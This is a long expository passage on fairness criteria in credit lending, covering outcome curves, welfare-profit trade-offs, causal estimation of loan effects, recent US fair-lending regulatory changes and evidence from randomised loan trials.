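| Budget δ | Highest affordable rate β_max | Rate the bank chooses | Δμ in group A |
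|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13.35 |
| 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.064 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.144 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |

The budget in the last row equals the profit the bank loses under demographic parity. It would pay for loans to 80 per cent of group A, the rate that parity produces. Under the outcome-maximising rule, the bank stops at 30 per cent and keeps the other 0.140 units, because any further loan would lower the group's average.

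The formula depends on the earlier condition that the bank is stricter than the borrower's interest requires. When collateral cuts the loss on a default to 1 unit, the maximum-utility rate of 60 per cent is past the peak. The bank would then have to give up profitable loans to raise the group's average, and a small budget might not be enough to bring the rate down to 30 per cent.

The next table compares all four rules. Its fifth column shows how much further group B's average score moves ahead of group A's.

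| Rule | Rates in A and B | Δμ in A | Δμ in B | Increase in the gap | Profit per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum utility | 0.2 and 0.8 | 12.3 | 49.2 | 36.9 | 0.476 |
| Outcome-maximising | 0.3 and 0.8 | 14.4 | 49.2 | 34.8 | 0.472 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.6 and 0.684 | 9.9 | 42.6 | 32.7 | 0.356 |
| Demographic parity | 0.8 and 0.8 | −2.1 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 0.332 |

In this example, reaching the peak costs the bank less than 1 per cent of its profit, because people with score 3 almost break even for the bank and there are few of them. The rule does not guarantee such a low cost. If the bank lost 10 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, lending to people with score 3 would cost it 14 per cent of its profit. If group A also had the distribution of the earlier group C, in which half the members have score 3, reaching the peak would cost two-thirds of the profit. If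 the bank would then give up at most 5 per cent of its profit, the selection rate would rise only from 40 to about 44 per cent, and the group's average would rise by 25.4 points instead of the possible 35.1.

The rule does not always help. The curve for the earlier group D already peaks at the maximum-utility rate, so even an unlimited budget would not raise the average.

### Scoring people for profit and for welfare

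A budget is one way to balance profit and welfare. Rolf and colleagues instead use the weight α described earlier, selecting everyone for whom (1 − α)p + αw is at least zero, where p is expected profit and w is the expected change in welfare.

Each value of α gives a policy that no other policy can beat on both total profit and total welfare. Plotting the two totals for these policies gives a curve called the Pareto frontier.

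The outcome-maximising rule fits into this scheme if p is the bank's utility and w is Δ(x) for members of group A and zero for members of group B. For a person in group A with score 3, the weighted sum is

(1 − α) × (−0.2) + α × 21

It is positive once α exceeds 0.2/21.2, or about 0.009. This threshold is small because welfare is measured in credit-score points and profit in units of one repaid loan. People with score 2 bring the bank a loss and also lose points, so the bank doesn't select them at any value of α. The frontier therefore runs from a profit of 0.476 and a mean change of 12.3 to a profit of 0.472 and a mean change of 14.4. Equal opportunity and demographic parity both lie well inside the frontier, because the bank could earn more while group A also gained more.

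Frontiers of this kind have diminishing returns. A policymaker who starts from maximum profit can first lend to the people whose loans add the most welfare per unit of profit lost. After that, each further unit of welfare costs more profit.

In practice a bank has only estimates of p and w. Rolf and colleagues show that if these estimates are calibrated, meaning right on average among people with the same estimates, then putting them into the same formula gives the best rule that uses those estimates alone.

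Without calibration, the rule may be worse than the best one, but the loss has a limit. Measured by the weighted sum of profit and welfare, it satisfies

loss ≤ (1 − α) × average error in p + α × average error in w

where the errors count as positive whether the estimate is too high or too low. The reason is that an error does damage only when it reverses a decision. A reversal requires the estimated sum and the true sum to be on opposite sides of zero, so the true sum cannot be further from zero than the size of the error.

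Suppose α is 0.02 and the bank believes that people with score 3 gain 5 points from a loan, when they actually gain 21. The true weighted sum is −0.196 + 0.42 = 0.224, but the estimate is −0.196 + 0.10 = −0.096, so the bank wrongly refuses them. It gives up 0.224 per person, which is less than the error of 0.02 × 16 = 0.32. The same error for people with score 5 would have no effect, because the bank would lend to them anyway.

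The bound does not guarantee that acting on a welfare estimate is better than ignoring it. Rolf and colleagues tested this on data about abalone, a type of shellfish, treating a catch of older animals as more sustainable. When they trained their models on only 33 animals, 1 per cent of the training data, the policies still offered a useful choice between profit and sustainability. With 16 animals, the welfare estimates were so poor that giving them any weight lowered welfare. A bank could have a similar problem, because it usually knows more about its own profits than about what later happens to borrowers.

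Their largest application uses 39,817 videos that YouTube's algorithm had recommended. The profit score rises with a video's view count, and the welfare score falls with the estimated probability that the video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy with the most engagement, a platform could raise average quality by 1.1 per cent while losing 0.1 per cent of engagement. Near the other end of the frontier, where α is 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3 per cent would reduce engagement by 5.2 per cent.

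These figures were calculated from existing data, without changing what viewers saw. Rolf and colleagues also compared the frontier with the real trade-off on 541 hand-labelled videos and found that the two had similar shapes. They call this check optimistic because the quality model was trained on the same labels.

### The welfare weights hidden in demographic parity

Rolf and colleagues also prove that a bank under a demographic-parity requirement makes the same decisions as a bank that balances profit against an implied measure of welfare. This measure counts selecting a member of the disadvantaged group as a benefit and selecting a member of the other group as a harm. The smaller the permitted gap between selection rates, the more weight this measure receives relative to profit.

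The sizes of these weights follow from the marginal conditions for a soft constraint, given earlier. A penalty of λ on the gap has the same effect as a bonus of λ/g_A on each loan in group A and a charge of λ/g_B on each loan in group B. In the running example, full parity corresponds to λ = 0.4, so the bonus is 0.4/0.2 = 2 units and the charge is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 units.

| Borrower | Bank's utility | Implied welfare | Sum | Decision under parity |
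|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, score 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | loan |
| Group A, score 1 | −2 | +2 | 0 | lottery |
| Group B, score 4 | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 | loan |
| Group B, score 3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | refusal |

The bonus is the same for every loan in group A, whatever the loan does to the borrower. A loan to a person with score 1 adds as much implied welfare as a loan to a person with score 5, although borrowers with score 1 lose 60 credit-score points on average and those with score 5 gain 66. This explains why demographic parity can push a group's selection rate past the peak of its outcome curve.

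Equal opportunity also implies weights, but they depend on the chance of repayment. Its marginal condition gives a bonus of about 3.8 units for each expected repayer in group A and a charge of about 0.65 units for each one in group B. A person in group A with score 1 earns a bonus of 0.40 × 3.8 = 1.5 units, too little to cover the bank's loss of 2. These weights match the borrowers' interests more closely because they rise with ρ(x), but they are never negative in group A, even for people a loan would harm.

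The equivalence concerns only the decisions made, so a supporter of demographic parity need not believe that loans to group B are harmful, or think in terms of welfare at all. But anyone who defends parity as a way to improve group A's outcomes is committed to something like these weights, which are hard to justify in lending.

### Should outcomes or parity come first?

The case for judging a rule by its consequences is strongest when a fairness criterion makes everybody worse off, as equal opportunity does in the running example. Compared with maximum utility, both groups gain less on average and the bank loses a quarter of its profit. Rolf and colleagues cite Hu and Chen (2020), who show more generally that always preferring the fairer of two classifiers sometimes means choosing one that is better for no group. They also cite researchers, including Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), who doubt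 whether any single definition of fairness can address wider concerns about social equity.

Supporters of parity can answer that they did not set out to protect average credit scores. If all groups have an equal claim to acceptance, a refusal can wrong someone even when it spares them a default. Rolf and colleagues accept that some applications may call for equal selection rates directly. Jury service is a plausible case, because members of every group should have the same chance of being called, whether or not they benefit from it. Lending is a weaker case, because people usually want a loan for what it lets them do, and a loan that ends in default can leave them with less than they had. In the example, someone who still wants parity for its own sake has to accept that group A's average will be 16.5 points lower than it could be.

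Another objection is that the outcome-maximising rule leaves out group B. Group B is no worse off than under maximum utility, but the rule treats similar people differently. In a population of 1,000, the bank lends to 20 people in group A with score 3 and refuses 80 people in group B with the same score, chance of repaying and expected gain (21 points).

The obvious remedy is to count the welfare of both groups, which would lead the bank to lend to everyone with a score of 3 or more. Its profit would fall to 0.456, or 96 per cent of the maximum, and group B's average would rise by 51.3 points instead of 49.2. However, the gap between the groups would grow by 36.9 points, the same as under maximum utility, because the extra loans would raise both averages by the same amount. Here the bank cannot both treat applicants with equal scores equally and use the extra loans to narrow the gap.

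The gap between the groups matters to many people who care about group fairness. Liu and colleagues point out that in their model the harm of denied opportunity appears as a growing disparity between the groups. A rule based only on group A's average does not account for that harm. Equal opportunity leaves the smallest gap of the four rules in the example, but it does so by holding back group B, and group A also ends up 4.5 points lower than under the outcome-maximising rule. A policymaker can add the gap to the objective, but has to decide how much of group A's progress to give up to narrow it.

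An average also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed within group A. If the group has 1,000 members, moving from maximum utility to the peak adds 100 loans to people with score 3. About 76 of them repay and gain 75 points each, while about 24 default and lose 150 points each. The group's average rises by 2.1 points, but the people who default would have been better off if the bank had maximised its profit.

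Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a loss counts against a gain. If a lost point matters twice as much as a gained one, a loan to someone with score 3 has an expected value of 57 − 72 = −15, and the bank should stop at the maximum-utility rate. The framework allows such judgements because w need not be a plain change in score. Rolf and colleagues add up separate welfare values for individuals, which is standard in economics but makes it harder to account for how one person's position compares with another's.

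Someone therefore has to choose the outcome, and that choice can decide the result. If a bank persuaded its regulator that a default loses a borrower 250 points, not 150, it would have no duty to lend to people with score 3, because their expected change would be 57 − 60 = −3. A consumer group could point instead to the New York Fed's measured fall of 87 points for low scorers. If that penalty applied to scores 1 and 2 and the gain stayed at 75, people with score 2 would gain 10 points on average. The peak would move from 0.3 to 0.6, and reaching it would cost the bank 13 per cent of its profit.

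Demographic parity is far easier to enforce than the outcome-maximising rule, because a regulator can check it by counting loans and applicants. Checking the outcome-maximising rule requires a model of how loans affect people, including those the bank has never accepted. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule's usefulness for regulation depends on that model's accuracy. Rolf and colleagues likewise say that their method shifts much of the difficulty to defining and predicting welfare.

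A regulator who requires parity also makes a judgement about how many loans group A should get, but without considering how the loans affect borrowers. The outcome-maximising rule is therefore the better guide when there is good evidence about borrowers' outcomes. When the evidence is poor, the rule's results may depend more on the chosen assumptions than on the borrowers.

### Separate cut-offs in US lending law

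A bank has to know who belongs to group A to apply the outcome-maximising rule to that group alone, and it usually needs the same information for demographic parity and equal opportunity. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B.

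The official commentary on that regulation, as revised in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a statistical credit-scoring system to use age under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. A lower cut-off for black applicants would therefore almost certainly count as disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic). The Act has no general exception for lenders who mean to help. A lender also cannot substitute a neutral-looking criterion, such as a postcode, if it designed the criterion as a stand-in for race in order to favour or disfavour people.

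A single cut-off raises a different legal question, because it can reject a much larger share of one group than of another. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral policy with this effect can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless the lender has a legitimate reason for it. The doctrine therefore never required equal selection rates. From 1977, the regulations under the Act stated that Congress had intended this "effects test" to apply to credit.

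Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact liability since April 2025. In an executive order of 23 April, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump set out to eliminate it as far as possible. He told all agencies to give its enforcement low priority, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). A year later, the CFPB amended Regulation B to state that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce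 disparate impact* (2026).

The CFPB bases its change on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but does not mention a policy's effects. It also worries that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will start to take race into account. Roughly 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report that invited courts to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. They also argued that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when a lender relies on an automated model.

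Disparate-impact claims are still allowed under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, permits them. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does too, and judges make the final decision on what that Act means. Some states also have their own disparate-impact rules. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices.

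The more important change for the outcome-maximising rule concerns special purpose credit programmes, an exception in the Act that lets lenders offer credit to people who would not qualify under ordinary standards. Until July 2026, a for-profit lender could limit such a programme to members of one racial group if it had a written plan that met certain conditions. A bank could have used one to offer loans to people in group A with score 3, whom it would otherwise have refused. The CFPB has now forbidden for-profit lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew guidance from 2022 that had encouraged the programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

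On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the new regulation. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A win for the plaintiffs could restore race-based credit programmes and the effects test, but it would not let a lender set separate cut-offs by race in its ordinary business.

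A bank can still take borrowers' outcomes into account without asking which group they belong to. In the running example, lending to everyone with a score of 3 or more brings group A to the peak of its outcome curve. This costs the bank 0.020 units of profit per head, compared with 0.004 if only group A received the extra loans, because four-fifths of them go to group B. If the bank were willing to give up only 0.004, it could lend to one in five of the people with a score of 3, chosen by lottery, and group A's average would rise by 12.7 points instead of 14.4.

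## The causal model behind the curve

An outcome curve predicts the effects of loans the bank may never have made. For each score x, Δ(x) has to be the change that a loan would cause in a borrower's score. This can differ from the change lenders observe among people who borrow.

Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, found such a difference in the trial of $600 credit-builder loans described earlier. Among people who could open the loan immediately, borrowers' scores rose by 11 points relative to non-borrowers' scores. But the loan's average effect was close to zero. The people who chose to borrow were already improving, so a lender who estimated Δ(x) from their records would have attributed to the loan a rise that it did not cause.

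### From group to new score

In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) rewrote the lending model as a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means the first helps determine the second. Each person has five variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A or B | – |
| X | credit score | group |
| T | 1 if the bank lends, 0 if it refuses | group, X |
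| Y | 1 if the person would repay a loan, 0 if not | group, X |
| X̃ | credit score afterward | X, T, Y |

Chance also affects each of the first four variables. The others determine the new score X̃ by the same rule as before: it is X + c₊ after a repayment, X + c₋ after a default and X after a refusal.

Y is a potential outcome, meaning what would happen to a person under a particular decision. It has a value even for people the bank refuses. No arrow runs from T to Y because the bank's decision does not change whether someone would repay, only whether anyone finds out.

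To predict the effect of a new policy, Creager and colleagues delete the equation that produced the bank's old decisions and put the new policy in its place. They leave every other equation alone. Each point on the outcome curve is the result of one such replacement:

Δμ(β) = E[X̃ − X | group A, do(threshold policy with selection rate β)]

E stands for the average, and "do" means somebody imposes the policy rather than observing cases where it happened to apply. In the running example, 94 per cent of borrowers in group A repay under the maximum-utility rule. If the bank lent to everyone in the group, 60.4 per cent would repay. The bank's records contain the first figure, but the right-hand end of the curve depends on the second.

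The method assumes that the other equations stay the same when the policy changes. That is plausible if one bank adjusts its cut-off slightly, but less so if every lender starts accepting people with score 1, because borrowers with several new loans might repay less often than borrowers with one.

Critics raise a different objection to the arrow from group to score, which Creager and colleagues acknowledge. The arrow treats race as a cause of a person's social position, whereas the critics see race as something society ascribes to people. Liu and colleagues largely avoid this dispute because they take each group's scores as given and need to know only how decisions affect outcomes. They consider that mechanism more tangible than the effects of race.

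An outcome curve cannot show what would happen if someone changed the causes of the score gap. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit, census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. They found that income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 per cent of the differences in repayment by race, class and hometown, and that childhood exposure explains more than half of the differences between hometowns. The curve compares lending rules for adults whose scores already reflect these influences.

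### Estimating the curve from past loans

Liu and colleagues assume that the success probability ρ(x) and the score changes are known. Creager and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. A bank can estimate many of the model's components from its own records, but it observes Y only for people who got loans.

Repayment outcomes can be missing for a large share of applicants. One German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Statisticians have tried to infer whether the other 5,780 applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one of these attempts and concludes that the data do not identify the quantity the method is supposed to correct for.

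Suppose the bank in the running example has always followed the maximum-utility rule. It knows group A's curve up to a selection rate of 0.2, where Δμ is 12.3. It has no repayment records for the other 80 per cent of the group, whose chance of repaying could in principle be anything from zero to one. With a gain of 75 points and a penalty of 150, the possible values of Δμ spread out quickly:

| Selection rate | Lowest possible Δμ | Highest possible Δμ | Actual Δμ |
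|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 0.3 | −2.7 | 19.8 | 14.4 |
| 0.6 | −47.7 | 42.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.8 | −77.7 | 57.3 | −2.1 |

The curve is therefore least certain at the high selection rates where the model predicts harm. The range narrows a little if we assume that people with scores below 4 repay no more often than people with score 4. At a selection rate of 0.8, this assumption lowers the upper limit to 46.5.

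### The doubly robust estimator

A simple way to fill the gap is regression. The analyst fits a formula to past borrowers, with the score and group as inputs, and applies it to everyone whom the new policy would select. But the formula then has to extrapolate to low scores from a sample made up mostly of high ones. Creager and colleagues recommend a doubly robust estimator, which uses the few relevant past decisions to correct the regression. It works as follows:

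1. Predict each person's score change under the new policy by regression. The prediction is zero for anyone whom the new policy would refuse.
2. Estimate the probability that the old policy would have treated this person as the new policy does.
3. If the old decision did match the new one, subtract the prediction from the actual score change and divide the difference by that probability. If it did not match, the correction is zero.
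4. Add the correction to the prediction, and average the results over the group.

In symbols, if f is the prediction, p the probability of a match, and C equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the estimate for one person is

f + (C/p) × (actual change − f)

Suppose the old bank lent to a random 10 out of 100 people with score 2, and the new policy would lend to all of them. The regression, fitted mainly to high scorers, predicts that each person would gain 5 points. Of the 10 borrowers, 6 repaid and 4 defaulted, so their average change was −15 points, which is 20 below the prediction. Each borrower had a one-in-ten chance of a loan and so counts as ten people. Averaged over all 100, the correction is −20 points, and the estimate becomes 5 − 20 = −15, the true value.

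The estimator is called "doubly robust" because only the regression or the probabilities need to be correct, not both. If the regression is correct, its errors average out to zero, even when they are divided by wrong probabilities. If the probabilities are correct, the correction makes up for a wrong regression, as in the example. The estimator can fail when both are wrong.

It can also be very noisy. If 7 of the 10 borrowers had repaid instead of 6, the estimate would have been +7.5 points. One borrower's outcome can therefore change whether loans to people with score 2 appear to help or harm them.

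Creager and colleagues tested the estimator on data simulated from the lending model, in which a past bank used a cut-off of 620 for everyone. They generated 13 data sets of 10,000 people and estimated the profit from a range of new cut-offs. The doubly robust estimator had a lower error than plain regression in both groups. The regression was especially inaccurate at low cut-offs, because the past bank had made few loans there. Results for score changes were similar, since profit and score change both depend linearly on repayment.

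They then let each method choose a pair of cut-offs that balanced profit against the gap in true positive rates. The doubly robust estimates led to better policies. (To measure that gap, Creager and colleagues estimated repayment under ten imaginary policies that hand out loans at random.)

### What the estimator assumes

The estimator needs **overlap**, meaning that at every score in each group, the old policy must have had some chance of making either decision. A strict cut-off violates this because the probability of a loan below it is zero, and the estimator divides by that probability. Creager and colleagues created overlap by reversing each of the simulated bank's decisions with a probability of 10 per cent, which most real banks do not do.

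It also requires that there be **no hidden confounding**, meaning that nothing outside the records influenced both the bank's decision and the chance of repayment. Zemel (2019), in the lecture *Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, names this as a special concern because causal assumptions are often impossible to test. A simulation cannot reveal the problem if, as here, the simulated bank decides only on the basis of the score and chance. (Creager and colleagues make a further assumption, called consistency, that a loan in the past data has the same effect as a loan under the new policy.)

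In an earlier variation of the example, half of the people with score 2 had an 80 per cent chance of repaying and half had a 40 per cent chance. Suppose loan officers could tell the two halves apart in interviews and made exceptions only for the better half. The recorded repayment rate at score 2 would be 80 per cent, and the estimator would predict a gain of 30 points per loan, although the average for everyone with that score is a loss of 15. At a selection rate of 0.6, the estimated Δμ would be 23.4 instead of 9.9.

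Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the assumption with a limit on how much the default rate of refused applicants could differ from that of borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. The analyst sets the limit, and the method returns a range instead of a single number. In the example, suppose a tenth of the people with score 2 got loans and 80 per cent of them repaid. The conclusion that such loans raise scores on average holds only if the repayment rate of the refused applicants would have been less than about 15 percentage points below that of the borrowers.

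Rambachan and colleagues studied loan applications to a large Australian bank and found that using different limits considerably changed whom their models classed as high or low risk. A standard analysis that ignored hidden confounding suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much confounding would eliminate this difference, so readers can judge whether that much is plausible.

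A lender can solve both problems by approving some rejected applicants at random. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) say in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* that this is common practice among credit-risk modelers. But if the running example is right, each experimental loan to someone with score 1 loses the bank 2 units and the borrower 60 points on average.

### What a refusal does

The basic model gives a refusal no effect on a person's score. *Delayed Impact* includes a more general version in a footnote. Let Δ_p(x) be the expected change for someone whom the bank selects and Δ_n(x) the expected change for someone whom it refuses. Then

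Δμ = Σ π(x) [τ(x)Δ_p(x) + (1 − τ(x))Δ_n(x)]

which is the same as

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x) [Δ_p(x) − Δ_n(x)] + Σ π(x)Δ_n(x)

The last sum is the group's average change if nobody gets a loan. It does not depend on the bank's policy, and it sets the height at which the curve starts. The slope at any selection rate is now Δ_p − Δ_n at the cut-off score, so the curve rises as long as a loan is better for the next person than a refusal.

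Suppose everyone the bank refuses loses 20 points. The bank's profit does not change, so it chooses the same selection rates as before.

| Selection rate in A | Rule | Δμ if refusal has no effect | Δμ if refusal costs 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no lending | 0 | −20 |
| 0.2 | maximum utility | 12.3 | −3.7 |
| 0.3 | outcome-maximising (original model) | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | equal opportunity | 9.9 | 1.9 |
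| 0.8 | demographic parity | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| 1.0 | loans for everyone | −14.1 | −14.1 |

The peak moves from 0.3 to 0.6 because people with score 2 lose 15 points on average from a loan but 20 from a refusal. Equal opportunity moves from second to first among the three main rules and now reaches the best possible outcome for group A. Demographic parity is still last, but it trails maximum utility by 2.4 points instead of 14.4.

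Maximum utility now lowers the group's average, which the earlier guarantee seemed to rule out. Liu and colleagues' results carry over unchanged if Δ_p − Δ_n rises with the score and Δμ is not negative at the maximum-utility rate, but the second condition fails here. The label "active harm" also becomes less informative, because the group would lose far more if the bank stopped lending.

Equal opportunity gives a group a better expected outcome than maximum utility if a refusal lowers an applicant's score by more than 6 points, and demographic parity does so above 24 points. Being refused may have only a small direct effect on a score, but Creager and colleagues point out that going without a loan may cause further financial problems. A refused applicant might also turn to an expensive lender, and Liberman and colleagues found that such loans could lower credit scores. Simulations still commonly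 leave out the effects of refusal, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does.

If refusals harm low scorers most, the shape of the curve may change too. Suppose people with score 1 lose 80 points when refused, because they have only the most expensive lenders left, while people with score 2 lose nothing. A loan is then 20 points better than a refusal for someone with score 1 and 15 points worse for someone with score 2. At some selection rates, lending to the highest scorers no longer gives the group its best average, and the curve can fall and then rise again.

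### When the scores are wrong

So far the bank has known everyone's true score. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the bank systematically underestimates group A's scores, it selects fewer people from the group than it would with correct scores, under both maximum utility and demographic parity.

The same holds for equal opportunity if the group's true positive rates are also higher than those the bank calculates from the understated scores. This extra condition is needed because the bank uses the scores twice under this criterion, once to predict its profit and once to work out what share of the would-be repayers it has reached.

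The case for fairness criteria is stronger when the bank underestimates people's chances of repaying, because the unconstrained bank then lends too little and a higher selection rate can help more. In the running example, suppose the people the bank scores at 3 actually repay as often as those with score 4. The bank acts on the scores it sees, so its selection rates stay at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The last column of the table shows the opposite error, in which these people repay only as often as those with score 2.

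| Rule | Δμ if scores are correct | Δμ if score 3 is really 4 | Δμ if score 3 is really 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum utility | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Equal opportunity | 9.9 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Demographic parity | −2.1 | 1.5 | −5.7 |

When the scores are too low, equal opportunity beats maximum utility and demographic parity no longer causes active harm. The region of relative improvement, which ended at a selection rate of 0.44, now extends to 0.62. When the scores are too high, the region disappears. (A bank that knew the true scores in the middle column would lend to 30 per cent of group A under maximum utility. Its rates under the two fairness criteria would not change, because the example has only five scores and small errors do not always move the optimum.)

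Real credit scores understate some groups' ability to repay but not others'. The Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants had somewhat lower scores than their repayment justified, apparently because their short credit histories resemble those of young people. It suggested that records of rent and other regular bills might give more complete information about ability to repay.

For black Americans, the evidence mostly suggests that scores are too high. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of black people and 47 per cent of white people fell seriously behind on a debt over the next four years. This difference of 14 percentage points is close to the 16 that separate scores 3 and 2 in the example. The figures cover any debt, including unpaid phone and electricity bills, so they do not measure how often people would repay a new loan.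 But they make it hard to defend fairness criteria simply by assuming that black borrowers' scores are too low.

Another finding from the same research project seems to support the assumption. Horwich (2026) reports in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* that among 25-year-olds who had never missed a payment and did not miss one later, black people's scores were on average more than 30 points lower than white people's.

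A gap of this kind can arise even if every score correctly reflects the chance of repayment. In the running example, ρ(x) is the same for both groups, yet would-be repayers have an average score of 2.6 in group A and 4.2 in group B. The score cannot distinguish individual repayers, so many of them are scored alongside people who look similar on paper but will default. Horwich notes a theoretical result that no risk score can remove both kinds of bias while the groups' delinquency rates differ. The comparison at a score of 650 is more relevant to the outcome curve, which depends directly on how often people with a given score repay. The 30-point gap shows that reliable people in group A would benefit from a more informative score.

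### Raising everyone's score to 600

If low scores keep group A from getting loans, a credit bureau could raise those scores. Creager and colleagues simulated this by adding the bureau to the graph. X now stands for a person's real creditworthiness, and the bureau turns it into the score the bank sees. In their experiment, the bureau reports a score of at least 600 for everyone. The paper gives the formula as min(X, 600), which would cap scores at 600, but the text describes a minimum score, so the formula should be max(X, 600).

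The change has no effect on a group if the bank's cut-off for that group is above 600. If the cut-off is lower, everyone in the group qualifies, including people unlikely to repay. The disadvantaged group's average outcome then gets worse. The bank's profit is more sensitive to the change under demographic parity than under equal opportunity, because demographic parity leads the bank to make more loans to people with inflated scores.

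In the five-score example, suppose the bureau reports every score below 3 as a 3. If the bank kept its cut-off for group A at score 2, it would now lend to the whole group, and Δμ would fall from 9.9 to −14.1. The bank could instead keep its selection rate at 0.6 and choose by lottery among the people it can no longer tell apart. On average, these people repay 52 per cent of the time and lose 33 points per loan, so Δμ would be −0.9. The curve would no longer rise between 0.2 and 0.3, because the bank could not identify the people with a true score of 3.

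Creager and colleagues consider the policy unrealistic because credit bureaus make their money from accurate scores. It still illustrates the risk of reforms that raise scores without adding information.

### What loans do to borrowers

Several lenders have approved randomly chosen applicants whom they would normally reject. These trials come close to measuring the slope of the outcome curve above the lender's usual selection rate, although most measure income or well-being instead of credit scores.

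In South Africa, a lender reconsidered a random selection of 787 rejected applicants, after excluding those whom loan officers considered clearly uncreditworthy. It approved 53 per cent of the selected applicants, mostly for four-month loans at an annual interest rate of 200 per cent. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports that employment and income were higher in the selected group six to twelve months later. Men reported more stress but fewer symptoms of depression. The loans were also profitable, so the lender's usual cut-off was too strict even for its own purposes. In the model's terms, the lender had misjudged u(x) for people it had never observed as borrowers.

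*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Nigeria that included applicants with lower credit scores. The lender approved half of the applicants regardless of their score, unless it suspected fraud. The first loans averaged about $15, at annual interest rates of 195 to 287 per cent, and 23 per cent of borrowers defaulted at least once. After about three months, approval had raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mainly by reducing depression. The trial ruled out large positive or negative effects on income, spending and resilience to shocks. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren and colleagues, 2025), reports the gain in well-being for people whom the lender would otherwise have turned down.

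The Nigerian result concerns tiny loans over a short period, and the main analysis includes only 1,618 of the trial's 46,937 people. It is still evidence against the idea that a loan to a low scorer usually does serious damage.

The largest gains come from Kenya, where Chen and colleagues compared 5,023 randomly approved borrowers with similar applicants who did not get a loan. The borrowers' reported monthly income rose by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group, and they were 23.5 per cent more likely to have work. But the main analysis includes only people who applied to the lender again. Borrowers whom the loan had hurt may have been less likely to reapply, which would inflate the average gain. Chen and colleagues found similar results for spending and travel in data that the lender's app collected automatically, but those data exclude people who deleted the app. Most earlier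 studies of digital loans found little effect on income.

American evidence on credit scores is less encouraging. Burke and colleagues found that after six months, a credit-builder loan had raised scores by about 15 points among the third of participants with the least existing instalment debt and lowered them by about 17 points among the third with the most.

Two people with the same score can therefore have very different values of Δ. An outcome curve based on the score alone averages over these differences. A bank that also looked at existing instalment debt could help more people at the same selection rate.

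### Is a higher score a better outcome?

In the South African trial, the loans improved people's incomes but had no effect on the level of their credit scores 13 to 27 months later. An outcome curve drawn from those scores would have been flat and missed the benefit. The expensive British loans had the reverse problem, because scores fell but later repayment did not get worse.

People can also raise or protect their scores in ways that make their lives worse. In a British survey described in the Centre for Responsible Credit's *Credit score marketing needs urgent reform*, 32 per cent of borrowers on low to middle incomes had cut back on daily expenses to preserve their scores, as had 45 per cent of those using credit specifically to improve a score. Three-quarters of borrowers would not ask their lender for help, and most people were unsure whether asking would damage their score. The debt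 charity StepChange also says worry about credit scores often leads people in financial difficulty to delay seeking help.

In the lending model, a borrower who goes without heating to make every payment gains 75 credit score points, the same as one who repays easily. The score matters because it affects whether people can borrow later and at what price. But it measures their standing with lenders, which a policy can improve without improving anything else.

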